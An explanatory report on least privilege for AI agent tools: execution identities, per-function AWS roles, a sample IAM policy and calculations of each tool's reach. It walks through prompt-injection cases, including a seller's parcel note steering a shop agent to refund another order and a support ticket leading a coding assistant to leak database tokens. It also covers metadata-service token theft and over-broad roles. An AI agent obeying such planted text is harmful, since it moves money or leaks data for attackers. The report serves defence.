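# Least privilege for AI agent tools: whose credentials a tool call runs under, and who executes it

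## From a model's tool call to a change in a backend

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it use tools. The model receives a request, outputs a tool call for an operation such as a database lookup, receives the result, and continues until it can answer. The operations take place in other systems, called backends. A shop's backends might include an order database and a payment service, both of which require a credential before they act on a request. Everything an agent does in a backend runs under some account, role or token, whose permissions set the upper limit on the harm a bad request can do.

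Least privilege is the rule, half a century old in computer security, that a program should have only the access its job requires. For agents, it raises the questions of whose credentials a call runs under and which program executes it. Products often settle both together, so they look like one decision. They are easier to tell apart after following a single call from start to finish.

### One call from start to finish

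For example, a shop might have 50,000 customers with four orders each on record, or 200,000 orders in all. The shop runs a support agent in its website's chat window and gives it four functions, each a single operation that the model can request. A customer named Ana has signed in.

| Function | Arguments | Effect | What Ana may properly ask for | What the backend holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| get_order | order number | returns one order, including any notes on it | her 4 orders | 200,000 orders |
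| issue_refund | order number, amount | pays money back on an order | her 4 orders | 200,000 orders |
| change_address | customer number, new address | overwrites a delivery address | her own address | 50,000 addresses |
| search_orders | a query in free-form SQL, the usual language of databases | runs the query on the order database | rows about her 4 orders | every table in the database |

An order number picks out one order. The argument of search_orders is itself a small program, and it can ask for everything at once.

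Ana writes that the lamp from order 48213 arrived broken and that she would like her 35 euros back. The application, the shop's own program that keeps track of who has signed in, passes her message and descriptions of the four functions to the agent platform, the hosted service that runs the model and the loop around it. The model first calls get_order and then produces a second tool call, a short structured text with the name issue_refund, the order number 48213 and the amount 35. No refund has been issued yet. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the developer documentation for one family of models, likewise describes the model's part as ending with the structured call, which another program has to execute.

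Next, a program checks the form of the call, including whether the named function exists, whether the order number is a whole number, and whether there is an amount. Developers define the permitted form in a schema, and Anthropic offers a strict setting under which the model's calls always match it. This check is useful, but it would pass a call to refund a stranger's lamp instead of Ana's, since both order numbers are whole numbers. It can also pass a value the model made up. Anthropic's documentation says that a model may guess a required value it lacks, such as filling in New York when a weather question doesn't name a city.

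The executing program then attaches a credential, which gives the call its authority. Before this step, the call was a short piece of text that anyone could have typed. The credential makes it a request from an identity that the payment service recognizes. This is the call's execution identity, meaning the account, role or token under which the call arrives.

Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorization means deciding what that party may do. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator gives to people or programs. An access token is a string, usually short-lived, that a program sends with a request to prove which identity and rights it is acting under.

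Last, the backend authenticates the credential, looks up its rights, and either pays the refund or rejects the request. The result goes back to the model, which writes Ana an answer.

Little of a tool call's authority comes from the model. Suppose a model outputs the same refund call three times. The payment service rejects the first call because it has no credential, and the second because it runs under a role that may only read orders. It issues the refund for the third, which runs under a role that may refund any order in the shop.

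The agent platform can invoke the backend itself (platform execution) or pass the call to the application, which runs it and returns the result (application execution). Anthropic similarly distinguishes server tools, which run on Anthropic's machines, from client tools, which run in the developer's application. Where the call runs determines which program presents the credential, but not whose credential it is. An application can run every customer's calls under one shared account, and a platform that holds the right token can run a call with only Ana's rights.

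### A note on the parcel

Suppose outside sellers also trade through the shop and can attach a note to a parcel, which get_order returns with the rest of the order. The seller of Ana's lamp writes in the note that the parcel comes from a faulty batch, and that support should also refund order 73310 in full before replying. The seller placed order 73310 himself from a second account, and he wants to keep both the goods and the money. That order has no connection to Ana or to any faulty batch.

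This is a prompt injection, which is text in something the model reads that steers it into actions its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* adds that the text comes from a third party rather than the user or the AI. If Ana typed a demand to refund a stranger's order, that would be an attempt to exceed her rights, not a prompt injection, but the same credential would determine whether the refund went through.

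As is typical of the attacks that now succeed, the seller's note contains no crude command to ignore earlier instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares such attacks to social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories. It reprints a 2025 email that posed as a follow-up on restructuring paperwork and mentioned in passing that the reader's assistant had full authorization to fetch employee profiles. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user prompt asked ChatGPT to go through the day's mail.

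A language model acts on such text because it has no separate channels for instructions and data. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing the two problems. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written program runs it. Developers can prevent this permanently because a database can receive the command and the typed-in data through separate channels. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, including the shop's instructions, Ana's complaint and the seller's note.

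### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the standard statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also note that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone asks whether a privilege has been misused.

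One of their examples closely resembles the support agent. An airline's reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline might well withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. In the shop, calling get_order is like looking up a booking by name, since the caller must supply an order number first, and calling search_orders is like printing the passenger list.

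Complete mediation, another of their eight principles, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, a requirement that is especially important for agents. For example, a payment service that checks each refund against the permissions of "support agent" checks every access, but it can't distinguish a request that originated with Ana from one that originated with the seller, so it doesn't meet the requirement to identify the source.

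Neither principle is an absolute rule. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" says that its principles "serve best as warnings" and that a violation should be reviewed carefully to see whether the trouble is real. An agent that only reads out opening hours can run for years under a credential with too many permissions without harming anyone, provided that nobody adds a function to it.

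### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The name for what the seller is attempting comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it a special licence to write in that directory.

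The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then considers the obvious repairs, and his reasons for rejecting them apply almost unchanged to agents. Making the compiler refuse file names in other directories would block people who have good reasons to send output there. Making it refuse names in SYSX would block people with proper access to SYSX who want to write there. Making it refuse the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and the programmers would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging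 output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the staff later added the licence. To discover the problem, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the licence, and could not state which one it was using for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when someone induces it to use, on their behalf, authority that they lack themselves. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize the holder to use it. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for a file of their own. They could not produce one for the billing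 file, so the attack would fail.

In the shop, the program that executes issue_refund corresponds to the compiler, the order number to the file name, and a credential valid for all orders to the licence for SYSX. The one real difference is that Tymshare's customer typed the file name himself, whereas the seller's text reaches the executing program through a model, which may or may not act on it. David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that, unlike the classical kind, it has no cure. That is persuasive about the model, where the confusion happens, but the deputy in the shop also includes the executing program, which holds the authority. That program is ordinary software with an ordinary credential, so developers can fix it with the methods that work for a classical confused deputy.

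### The argument and its weak points

Put as premises, the case for restricting an agent's credentials runs like this:

Premise 1: Text that the model reads can steer the tool calls it makes.

Premise 2: The program that executes those calls holds authority that the author of the text lacks.

Premise 3: The backend learns only the identity of that program.

Conclusion: The author of the text can borrow the program's authority.

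The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that nothing between the model and the backend compares the call's arguments with what Ana is entitled to. If a developer has built such a check, the conclusion can be false even though all three premises are true.

Premise 1 is the most disputed, because it concerns the models, which keep improving. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, most of them from 2025. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The contestants could read the conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew the exact tool call they had to provoke. A real seller would know much less, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper bound. The average is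 higher in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes many older models, where an evaluating model judged 19.6% of attacked runs to be compromised.

There is good evidence for the view that better training will close the gap. A hidden sentence on a web page no longer reliably hijacks a frontier model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing the developer's own system card, that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

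Still, the premise only requires that text *can* steer the model, and every test so far has found that it can. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that older tests were close to saturation, but that a stronger automated attacker broke the most robust model they tried in about a third of scenarios when the protections outside the model were switched off. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 resisted injections typed directly into the chat well, but attacks that arrived through tools and external content succeeded more often. A note on a parcel arrives through a tool. OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

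A low attack success rate protects less than it seems to when the attacker can try again. At 0.5%, the best result in the competition, a seller who ships 200 parcels with a different note on each would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^200), if the attempts were independent. The true figure for a current model and an ordinary criminal is surely lower. But a shop would not accept a payment service that checked permissions correctly 99.5% of the time. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to an access check that works in 99% of cases, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

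The developer also can't just train the model to ignore every instruction it comes across. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents are often useful because they adjust a task to what they find. If, according to the note on Ana's parcel, damaged lamps of this type needed a photograph before any refund, the agent should ask her for one. Such a note differs from the seller's trick in where the text came from and how much it changes the task, but current agents have no reliable record of an instruction's source.

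The reply has another problem, which would remain even if training succeeded completely. Shops limit what their human staff can do without implying that the staff are gullible. OpenAI gives the example of a support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will mislead the worker, but fixed rules in the software cap how much any one customer can get. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist such pressure better than a person does, but still recommends the limits. A model can also cause harm when nobody is trying to deceive it. If it guesses a missing order number, as it might guess a missing city, it can refund the wrong order. Saltzer and Schroeder's first reason for least privilege was to limit the damage from accidents.

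Premise 2 is a matter of degree. With a credential valid for the whole shop, the executing program can refund any of 200,000 orders, while the seller can refund none. If the program acted with Ana's rights only, the seller would still lack those rights and could still use them through the agent, but they would cover only four orders, and 73310 is not one of them. The premise becomes false only when the agent can do nothing beyond what the writer of the text could do himself. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that would achieve this: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The rule is attractive for a mail assistant that reads messages from strangers, but it would stop the shop's agent from refunding Ana's lamp, because the agent has to read the order before it can judge the refund, and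 the order contains the seller's note.

Premise 3 describes a common setup that developers can change. If one shared account carries the calls of all 50,000 customers, the payment service receives that account's name and an order number, and the log shows the same. Saltzer and Schroeder called an identity used by several individuals a protection group. They defined the holder of permissions as the unit of accountability, so here 50,000 people share one unit. An application can instead send a token that stands for Ana, which lets the backend identify whom the call is for and refuse a call on order 73310. But the token doesn't show that a seller's note prompted the call, so the payment service couldn't distinguish a malicious refund on one of Ana's own four orders from one she wanted.

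The shop therefore has little control over the first premise, beyond choosing a good model, and a great deal over the other two. David C recommends planning for the worst case, as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. That requires knowing each call's reach, which is everything a manipulated call could read or change, given its execution identity and the function's code. If all four of the shop's functions run under one credential with full rights to the database and the payment service, issue_refund can reach 200,000 orders, change_address can reach 50,000 addresses, and search_orders can reach the entire database, where a free-form SQL query can delete rows as well as read them.

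## A separate service role for each function

The most direct way to fix a credential with full rights is to replace it with several narrower ones. Each of the shop's functions gets its own service role, an execution identity that belongs to a piece of software and stays the same whichever customer is in the chat. Developers can make this change without retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, and the limits still hold when a note on a parcel has completely fooled the model. The change removes most of the danger from search_orders but very little from issue_refund.

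In this example, the shop is a customer of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), because AWS publishes an itemized list of the relevant permissions.

### Three permissions behind one refund

Suppose the shop runs its agent on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a hosted agent platform, and keeps the code for each of the agent's four functions in AWS Lambda, a service that runs a small program whenever an authorized caller invokes it. AWS also calls each of these programs a function, and here each Lambda function carries out exactly one of the agent's functions.

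When the model outputs Ana's refund call, Bedrock invokes the Lambda function for issue_refund, which contacts the payment service. This involves three permissions that people often confuse.

| Permission | Belongs to | What it controls | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's role | the agent | what the platform may use while it runs the agent | the model, the files that describe the functions |
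| Resource policy | the Lambda function | who may invoke the function | the support agent may invoke issue_refund |
| Execution role | the Lambda function | what the function's code may touch | read orders, send refunds |

AWS's *Create a service role for Amazon Bedrock Agents* lists the permissions in the agent's role: running particular models, reading the schema files, querying any attached collections of documents, and a few optional ones, such as calling other agents. The list doesn't include permission to invoke a Lambda function.

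That permission is in the resource policy, which the shop attaches to the Lambda function. The policy lets the Bedrock service invoke this one function. AWS also recommends a condition that specifies the shop's account number and its agent's identifier. Bedrock works for every AWS customer, so without the condition the policy would let Bedrock invoke the function no matter whose agent it was running. This would be the confused deputy problem Hardy described, with Bedrock in place of the compiler.

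Once the code is running, it uses the execution role. AWS's *Defining Lambda function permissions with an execution role* explains that Lambda assumes this role automatically at every invocation, provided that the role's trust policy (the list of parties who may assume it) includes Lambda. When the code calls another AWS service, the call is made under the execution role rather than the agent's role or Ana's identity.

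An auditor who reads only the agent's role will find access to a model, a schema file and perhaps some help articles, and may wrongly report that the agent can't move money, when it can do so through the Lambda function. A developer might tighten the resource policy until only the support agent can invoke issue_refund. This blocks other callers, but the seller's refund still gets through because it arrives via the support agent. In August 2026 AWS (2026) gave administrators much finer control over resource policies, including conditions on the caller's network address. These controls help restrict who may invoke a function but don't affect what the function does afterwards. Of the three permissions, only the execution role limits a manipulated refund call once it has started.

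On AgentCore, AWS's newer platform, the permission to invoke moves to the service role of the gateway that connects the agent to its functions. AWS requires that role to include permission to invoke each Lambda function, so the agent may still be able to invoke a function after a developer moves to AgentCore and deletes the old resource policy. A function in a different account does need a resource policy, and both that policy and the role's policy have to allow the call, as Classmethod's *AWS Lambda Now Supports Full IAM Resource-Based Policies* notes. For AgentCore's own resources, either kind of policy can allow a request, and an explicit denial in one overrides the other, according to AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The function's execution role does the same job on both platforms.

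Administrators' own permissions also deserve protection. Trend Micro's *Restrict Agent Action Group Lambda Functions*, a rule for auditing Bedrock agents, points out that an attacker who can edit an agent's list of functions can add a malicious Lambda function. A narrow execution role on issue_refund wouldn't prevent that, because the attacker's function runs under its own role.

### A policy for issue_refund

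To pay Ana, the code of issue_refund reads her order to see what she paid and then sends a request to the payment service. Assume that the orders are in a relational database hosted by AWS, and that the payment service sits behind Amazon's API Gateway, which can check the AWS role on each incoming request. This policy, attached to the execution role, is enough:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
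  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "SendRefund",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "execute-api:Invoke",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:execute-api:eu-central-1:123456789012:a1b2c3/prod/POST/refunds"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ReadOrders",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "rds-db:connect",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:rds-db:eu-central-1:123456789012:dbuser:cluster-EXAMPLE/refund_reader"
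    },
    {
      "Sid": "WriteLog",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["logs:CreateLogStream", "logs:PutLogEvents"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:eu-central-1:123456789012:log-group:/aws/lambda/issue_refund:*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The Version line gives the version of the policy language, written as a date. Statement contains the list of rules. Each rule has a Sid, a label for human readers that grants nothing. "Effect": "Allow" makes the rule a permission. AWS denies any request that no rule allows, so the policy doesn't need a rule that forbids deleting tables.

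In each rule, Action is what the role may do, and Resource is what it may do it to. In SendRefund, the action is sending a request through API Gateway. The string after Resource is the resource's full name: the region, the shop's account number, the identifier of the payment interface, its live version (prod), and the only kind of request the role may send, a POST to the path /refunds. If the payment service also had a path for changing the shop's bank account, this role couldn't use it.

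ReadOrders allows the code to log in to the database as a user named refund_reader. AWS controls only the login. Permissions in the database determine what refund_reader can do after that, and the administrator has to set them separately with an SQL command such as `GRANT SELECT ON orders TO refund_reader`, which permits reading the orders table and nothing else. This step is easy to forget. If refund_reader were the database's administrator account, the policy would look just as tidy but would let the code erase the database.

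WriteLog lets the function write entries to its own log. AWS's *Operating Lambda*, a guide for developers, notes that a function without this permission still runs but can't record anything, so nobody could later check its log to find out who refunded order 73310. The asterisk at the end of the line is a wildcard that covers only the entries in one function's log. An asterisk alone after Resource would cover every object in the account that the action can apply to, and AWS advises against such permissions in any live system.

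The policy contains no customer, no order number and no amount. That will matter for the refund.

### Calculating reach

Set notation shows how a call's execution identity and the function's code together determine what the call can reach. The notation is this report's own and is not standard in the security literature.

Let P(f) be everything that the role of function f permits. Let D(f) be everything that the function's code can be made to do by some choice of arguments. The members of both sets are single operations on single objects, such as "refund order 73310" or "read order 48213". Then:

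- the reach of a call to f is R(f) = P(f) ∩ D(f), the operations that are in both sets;
- the reach of the agent is the union of R(f) over all the functions the model can call, with each operation counted once.

The overlap is the right measure because an operation happens only if the code attempts it and the role allows it. "Some choice of arguments" includes absurd and hostile arguments, since an attacker may choose them.

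For simplicity, we count three operations (read, change and delete) on each of the shop's 200,000 orders and 50,000 addresses, plus one refund per order, and ignore the database's other tables. A single shared role with full rights permits 600,000 operations on orders, 150,000 on addresses and 200,000 refunds, or 950,000 in all. With four roles, get_order may read orders, issue_refund has the policy above, change_address may overwrite addresses, and search_orders may read the orders table. We assume for now that the code of all four tools has no bugs.

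| Function | D(f), what the code can do | Reach with one shared role | Reach with its own role |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_order | read any order | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| issue_refund | read or refund any order | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| change_address | overwrite any address | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| search_orders | run any SQL command | 750,000 | 200,000 |
| The whole agent | | 950,000 | 450,000 |

Three of the four rows don't change. The code of get_order can only look up an order, so a role that could also delete orders wouldn't extend its reach. The whole reduction of 500,000 comes from search_orders, whose code will run any SQL statement.

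The shop could therefore get the same reduction by taking search_orders away from the agent, without splitting any roles. The other three functions would then have a combined reach of 450,000 even under the shared role. AWS similarly advises using small, single-task functions rather than all-purpose ones, because developers find it harder to work out which permissions an all-purpose function needs and tend to grant too many. Removing a general function is the better repair if the agent can do its job without it; otherwise, the role has to limit what the function can reach.

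The totals are only a rough guide to harm. A refund costs the shop money, while reading an order does no harm unless the data leaks. The totals also don't reflect what functions can do in combination. An agent that can read private data and write somewhere the attacker can read is much more dangerous than an agent that can do only one of these.

### General code under a broad role

A 2025 demonstration used a tool almost identical to the shop's search_orders. Supabase, a database host, provides a program that offers database operations to AI agents as tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The security firm General Analysis, quoted in Willison (2025), *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, described a developer who uses this program with the coding assistant Cursor and asks for the latest support tickets. One ticket, written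 by an attacker, contains instructions to read a table named integration_tokens and post its contents as a new message in the same ticket. The assistant may follow these instructions. The attacker can then read the tokens by refreshing the ticket page, as the security company Pomerium describes.

The database had row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each user may see. These rules didn't stop the query because the assistant was working under service_role, an identity exempt from them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) rejects the word "bypass" and says the database enforces the rules fully. It also concedes that Supabase's MCP program may run with higher privileges, and did so in this case, so the two sides disagree mostly about wording. Supabase adds that it had no reports of customers losing data this way, so the case is evidence only of what the set-up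 permits.

In the notation above, D(f) was every SQL command and P(f) was nearly the whole database, so their overlap was also nearly the whole database. Using a database user with access only to the ticket tables would not have changed D(f). The attacker's text could still have led the model to query integration_tokens, but the database would have rejected the query.

A service role should limit both the operations a tool can run and the tables it can reach. Supabase's recommended settings limit only the operations. In the current read-only mode, Supabase runs the agent's SQL as a database user that can't write but can still read every table. This blocks the demonstrated attack at the step where the assistant posts the tokens into the ticket, but the data could leave by another route, such as a different tool that sends messages. Willison still sees an enormous risk in a read-only connection,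 and Supabase itself calls prompt injection the main concern in that mode. A role for search_orders should therefore have read access to the orders table and no other permissions.

### Flawed code and stolen credentials

The table applies only to code without bugs. Suppose change_address builds its SQL command by pasting in the new address as text. A customer can then enter an address that ends the intended command and starts another. Checking the form of the call won't catch this, because an address is free text. The bug expands D(change_address) from overwriting addresses to running any SQL command.

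Under the shared role, the bug raises the function's reach from 50,000 operations to 750,000. Under its own role, which may overwrite the address column and read the customer numbers needed to find the right row, the function's reach stays at 50,000 addresses. The bug then can't affect the orders, but it still does harm, because an attacker can overwrite all 50,000 addresses with one call instead of needing one call for each.

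Such bugs still turn up in widely used software. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P · supabase/supabase*, a vulnerability record, describes one in Supabase Studio, the company's web interface for managing databases. Code meant to make input values harmless left unchanged any text that began with "ARRAY[" and ended with "]". The text came from a web page's URL, and the resulting SQL ran under Studio's service role. Anthropic found the flaw by analysing the code and had not yet reproduced it in a running system. No agent was involved, but the same combination of a small text-handling error and a role that permits almost anything is the main concern with agent tools.

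Another common flaw, server-side request forgery, lets an attacker choose the address to which a function sends a web request. If get_order fetches the parcel's tracking page from a link the seller supplies, the seller could supply a link to an internal address that outsiders can't reach. On many cloud machines, one such address belongs to the metadata service, from which a program can get the credentials of the identity it runs under.

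*Double Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, shows how much can depend on the credentials an agent runs under. The researchers built an agent on Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform and gave it a tool that only sent a request to the metadata service and returned the result. The result included an access token for the agent's default identity. Google creates one such identity for each product in each customer project, so the agents that run on that product within a project share a role.

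With the token, the researchers could work outside the agent and list and read every file store in the customer's project, although the tool contained no code for reading files. They also downloaded software packages from private Google repositories that ordinary customer accounts couldn't open.

An attacker who steals a function's credential can run their own code instead of the function's, so their reach is no longer limited to D(f) but extends to all of P(f). This is the strongest case for narrow roles, since carefully written functions offer no protection once the token has leaked. If a get_order function had its own role, a thief with its token could read orders. With the shared role, they could also empty the database and issue refunds.

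In the same demonstration, the role's limits protected some data. The researchers found the name of a restricted Google file store and tried to open it, but failed because the identity had no permission there. The token was also technically valid for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but by default the identity had no rights to the data in them.

Unit 42 wrote the malicious tool themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence of how easily an outsider could make a legitimate tool send that request, though it is good evidence of how much damage the request can cause. Google responded by revising its documentation and recommending that customers replace the default identity with a dedicated service account that has only the permissions the agent needs.

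### Separate in name only

Creating separate roles isn't enough if they all grant the same permissions. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* examined a starter toolkit for AWS's AgentCore that sets up an agent and its execution role with a single command. The roles' policies used wildcards instead of naming specific resources, so an agent could read the stored conversations of every other agent in the account, download any agent's software package, and start any other agent.

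The attacker then needed only a long memory identifier to read another agent's conversations. The role allowed Unit 42 to download the target's software package, and they found the identifier in a file inside it. AWS told the researchers that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. That is a fair answer for a toolkit meant for quick trials, but developers often move such trials into production.

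P(f) also has to include whatever the role can do through other programs, as the AgentCore case shows. The toolkit's roles could invoke any code interpreter in the account, meaning a tool that runs code the agent supplies, and each interpreter runs under its own role. An agent with few permissions could look for an interpreter with many and run code with that interpreter's permissions. Similarly, if get_order's role could invoke the Lambda function behind issue_refund, a thief with get_order's token could send refunds, even though the word "refund" doesn't appear in get_order's policy.

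### The same 200,000 refunds

Separate service roles don't protect against the seller's note. If the note misleads the model into calling issue_refund for order 73310, the code reads the order and sends a POST request to /refunds. Its role allows both actions, so the payment service issues the refund.

The role's policy treats this refund the same as Ana's because it covers only the kind of request and its destination, and the order number is inside the request. Both refunds go to the same path under the same identity. Giving issue_refund its own role therefore leaves its reach at 200,000 refunds, the same as with the shared role. That would be 7 million euros if Ana's 35 euros were a typical amount.

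Tightening the policy further doesn't solve this. If the shop removed the permission to send refunds, the agent couldn't help Ana either. The shop could create a role for each customer, but it would need 50,000 roles and a reliable way to pick the right one for each call. That would amount to running each call with the user's own rights.

The shop can shrink D(f) instead. Barking Iguana's *Designing Safe Tool Schemas for an Agent Action Group* (2026), a tutorial written with the help of a language model, proposes a refund function without an amount argument. The code looks up the order's total and refunds that, so nobody can get the model to refund more. The code also confirms that the order belongs to the signed-in customer. If the shop implements this check correctly, the code alone reduces D(issue_refund) from 200,000 refunds to Ana's four.

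A separate role still helps here because it protects the check, which is only a few lines in one function. If all four functions share a role, an attacker who steals the token from get_order can skip the check by sending refund requests directly to the payment service. With separate roles, that token doesn't authorize refunds.

### The cost of many roles

The usual objection to separate roles is the work of maintaining them. The compliance company iCompaas recommends them but lists the extra effort of managing and reviewing a role for every function as a drawback. The shop has only four functions, but a larger business might have forty, each with a policy that somebody has to write and keep up to date. Permissions that are too narrow also make functions fail, and developers will be tempted to fix them by putting an asterisk in the policy, which allows more than the function needs. The business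 then has forty roles to maintain and little added security.

Setting up the roles is the easy part. When a developer creates a Lambda function, AWS by default creates a role for that function alone, which can only write to a log. Sharing a role takes an extra step. AWS also provides policy templates for common needs. For example, a developer can name the template for reading files and the file store it should apply to, and AWS's deployment tool writes the full policy.

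Reviewing separate roles takes more work, but a shared role needs reviewing too. As AWS points out, a permission added to a shared role goes to every function that uses it. Tymshare's compiler became dangerous in much the same way, when it was given an extra licence. Suppose the shop's functions share one role, and a developer adds the right to delete old orders because a new clean-up function needs it. Someone should then check every other function for ways to misuse that right. With separate roles, they only need to check the clean-up function. In practice, most teams with a shared role skip this review, so the shared role seems to need less work than it does.

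Software can also do some of the checking. Spectral's rule *Ensure that your Amazon Lambda functions do not share the same AWS execution role* detects any two functions with a common role, which Spectral rates as low risk. Trend Micro has a rule that detects agent functions whose role has administrator rights or allows every action, which it rates as high risk. The companies use their own scales, but the order seems right, since sharing a narrow role is a smaller mistake than having a separate one that allows everything. Trend Micro's check is rather coarse. By its published criteria, it would pass a role that permits every operation on the order database, as long as the policy doesn't allow every action in AWS.

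AWS recommends one role per function, even where two functions start with identical policies, because their needs may later diverge. For the shop this means only three extra roles, so the added work is a weak objection. A team with forty functions and little time could reasonably start with those that accept free-form input or move money, and let a group of simple lookups share a read-only role for a while. In the shop, giving search_orders its own role and trimming the role the other three share would be enough to reduce the agent's reach to 450,000. Splitting the remaining roles wouldn't reduce it further, but it would keep a bug or stolen token in one function from exposing the others, which justifies writing three short policies.

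The larger difficulty is knowing which permissions to put in each policy. The policy for issue_refund was short because the function does two simple things and its author could name both. AWS's permissions are very fine-grained, and according to its own guide, it can be challenging to determine exactly which ones a function needs.

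## Working out how little a function needs

A function with too few permissions fails quickly. If issue_refund can't read orders, the first refund produces an error, and a developer fixes the policy the same day. A function with too many permissions keeps working, sometimes for years, so developers rarely notice the surplus and their policies tend to grow.

### Why permissions start broad

At the start of a project, nobody knows exactly which requests a function will make, so developers often give it a broad policy and plan to trim it later. The temptation to grant broad access is stronger with agents, which are useful because they can improvise. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that this leads developers to give an agent a wide set of tools and credentials at setup. The broad policy then moves into production with the code. By then, every test has passed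 under it and nobody has tried a narrower one, so trimming it seems risky.

New integrations can also leave a function with permissions it no longer needs. Suppose the shop connects get_order to a carrier's tracking service and lets the function's role read the carrier's key. A year later, the shop changes carriers. Someone gives the role access to the new key because tracking would fail without it, but they may not remove access to the old one because nothing fails if it stays. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, warns that coding agents can now build tools for other agents, which could produce integrations faster than people can review them.

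Sometimes the developer can't request only the access a function needs. Many online services admit outside programs through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without revealing the password. The service divides access into scopes, each of which permits a fixed set of methods (single operations such as reading a message), so a program that needs one method gets every other method in the scope too. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, counted 79 methods but only 10 scopes in Gmail, and 81 methods but only 5 scopes in Google Storage.

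But coarse scopes explain only part of the excess. The same researchers examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that permit 50 methods, including changing and deleting mail, although its interface advertised only reading. Narrower scopes permitting 32 methods would have supported everything the connector did.

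1Password, which makes password managers, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. The results suggest that broad standing access is common. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 40% of the developers surveyed give agents persistent access to systems and secrets, so the access outlasts the task. At about four in ten organizations, agents reach data they weren't approved to access. Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, describes the usual sequence as "deployment first, governance retrofit, incident, actual policy".

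1Password is building a broker that issues credentials to agents, so it benefits if companies worry about this. The 40% figure is still fairly credible because developers were describing their own habits. In addition, 33% of developers who use agents reported a breach or security incident tied to non-human accounts with too many privileges. That figure deserves more caution because these accounts can include ordinary service accounts, and respondents had to judge the cause themselves.

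Developers also have a legitimate reason to leave access broad. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of agent developers, found that reducing risk often meant limiting the autonomy and tool use that made the product an agent.

### Reading the code, then the logs

The simplest way to find a smaller set of permissions is to read the function's code and list every request it makes. This works for issue_refund but not for search_orders, because search_orders accepts any SQL command and its code doesn't show which ones the shop needs.

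Reading code can also miss tools that a developer has forgotten. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines it with trial runs. The program scans the code for possible tools, prompts the agent to use each one in a controlled environment, and checks the record to confirm that the call took place. Across 500 agents assembled from a pool of 20 tools, it found 99.7% of the tools and reported none that didn't exist. The resulting list of tools is reliable, but a developer still has to work out which permissions each one needs.

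The shop could run search_orders under a broad read-only role in a test system for a month, use access logs to record every table it reads, and write a policy that permits only those tables.

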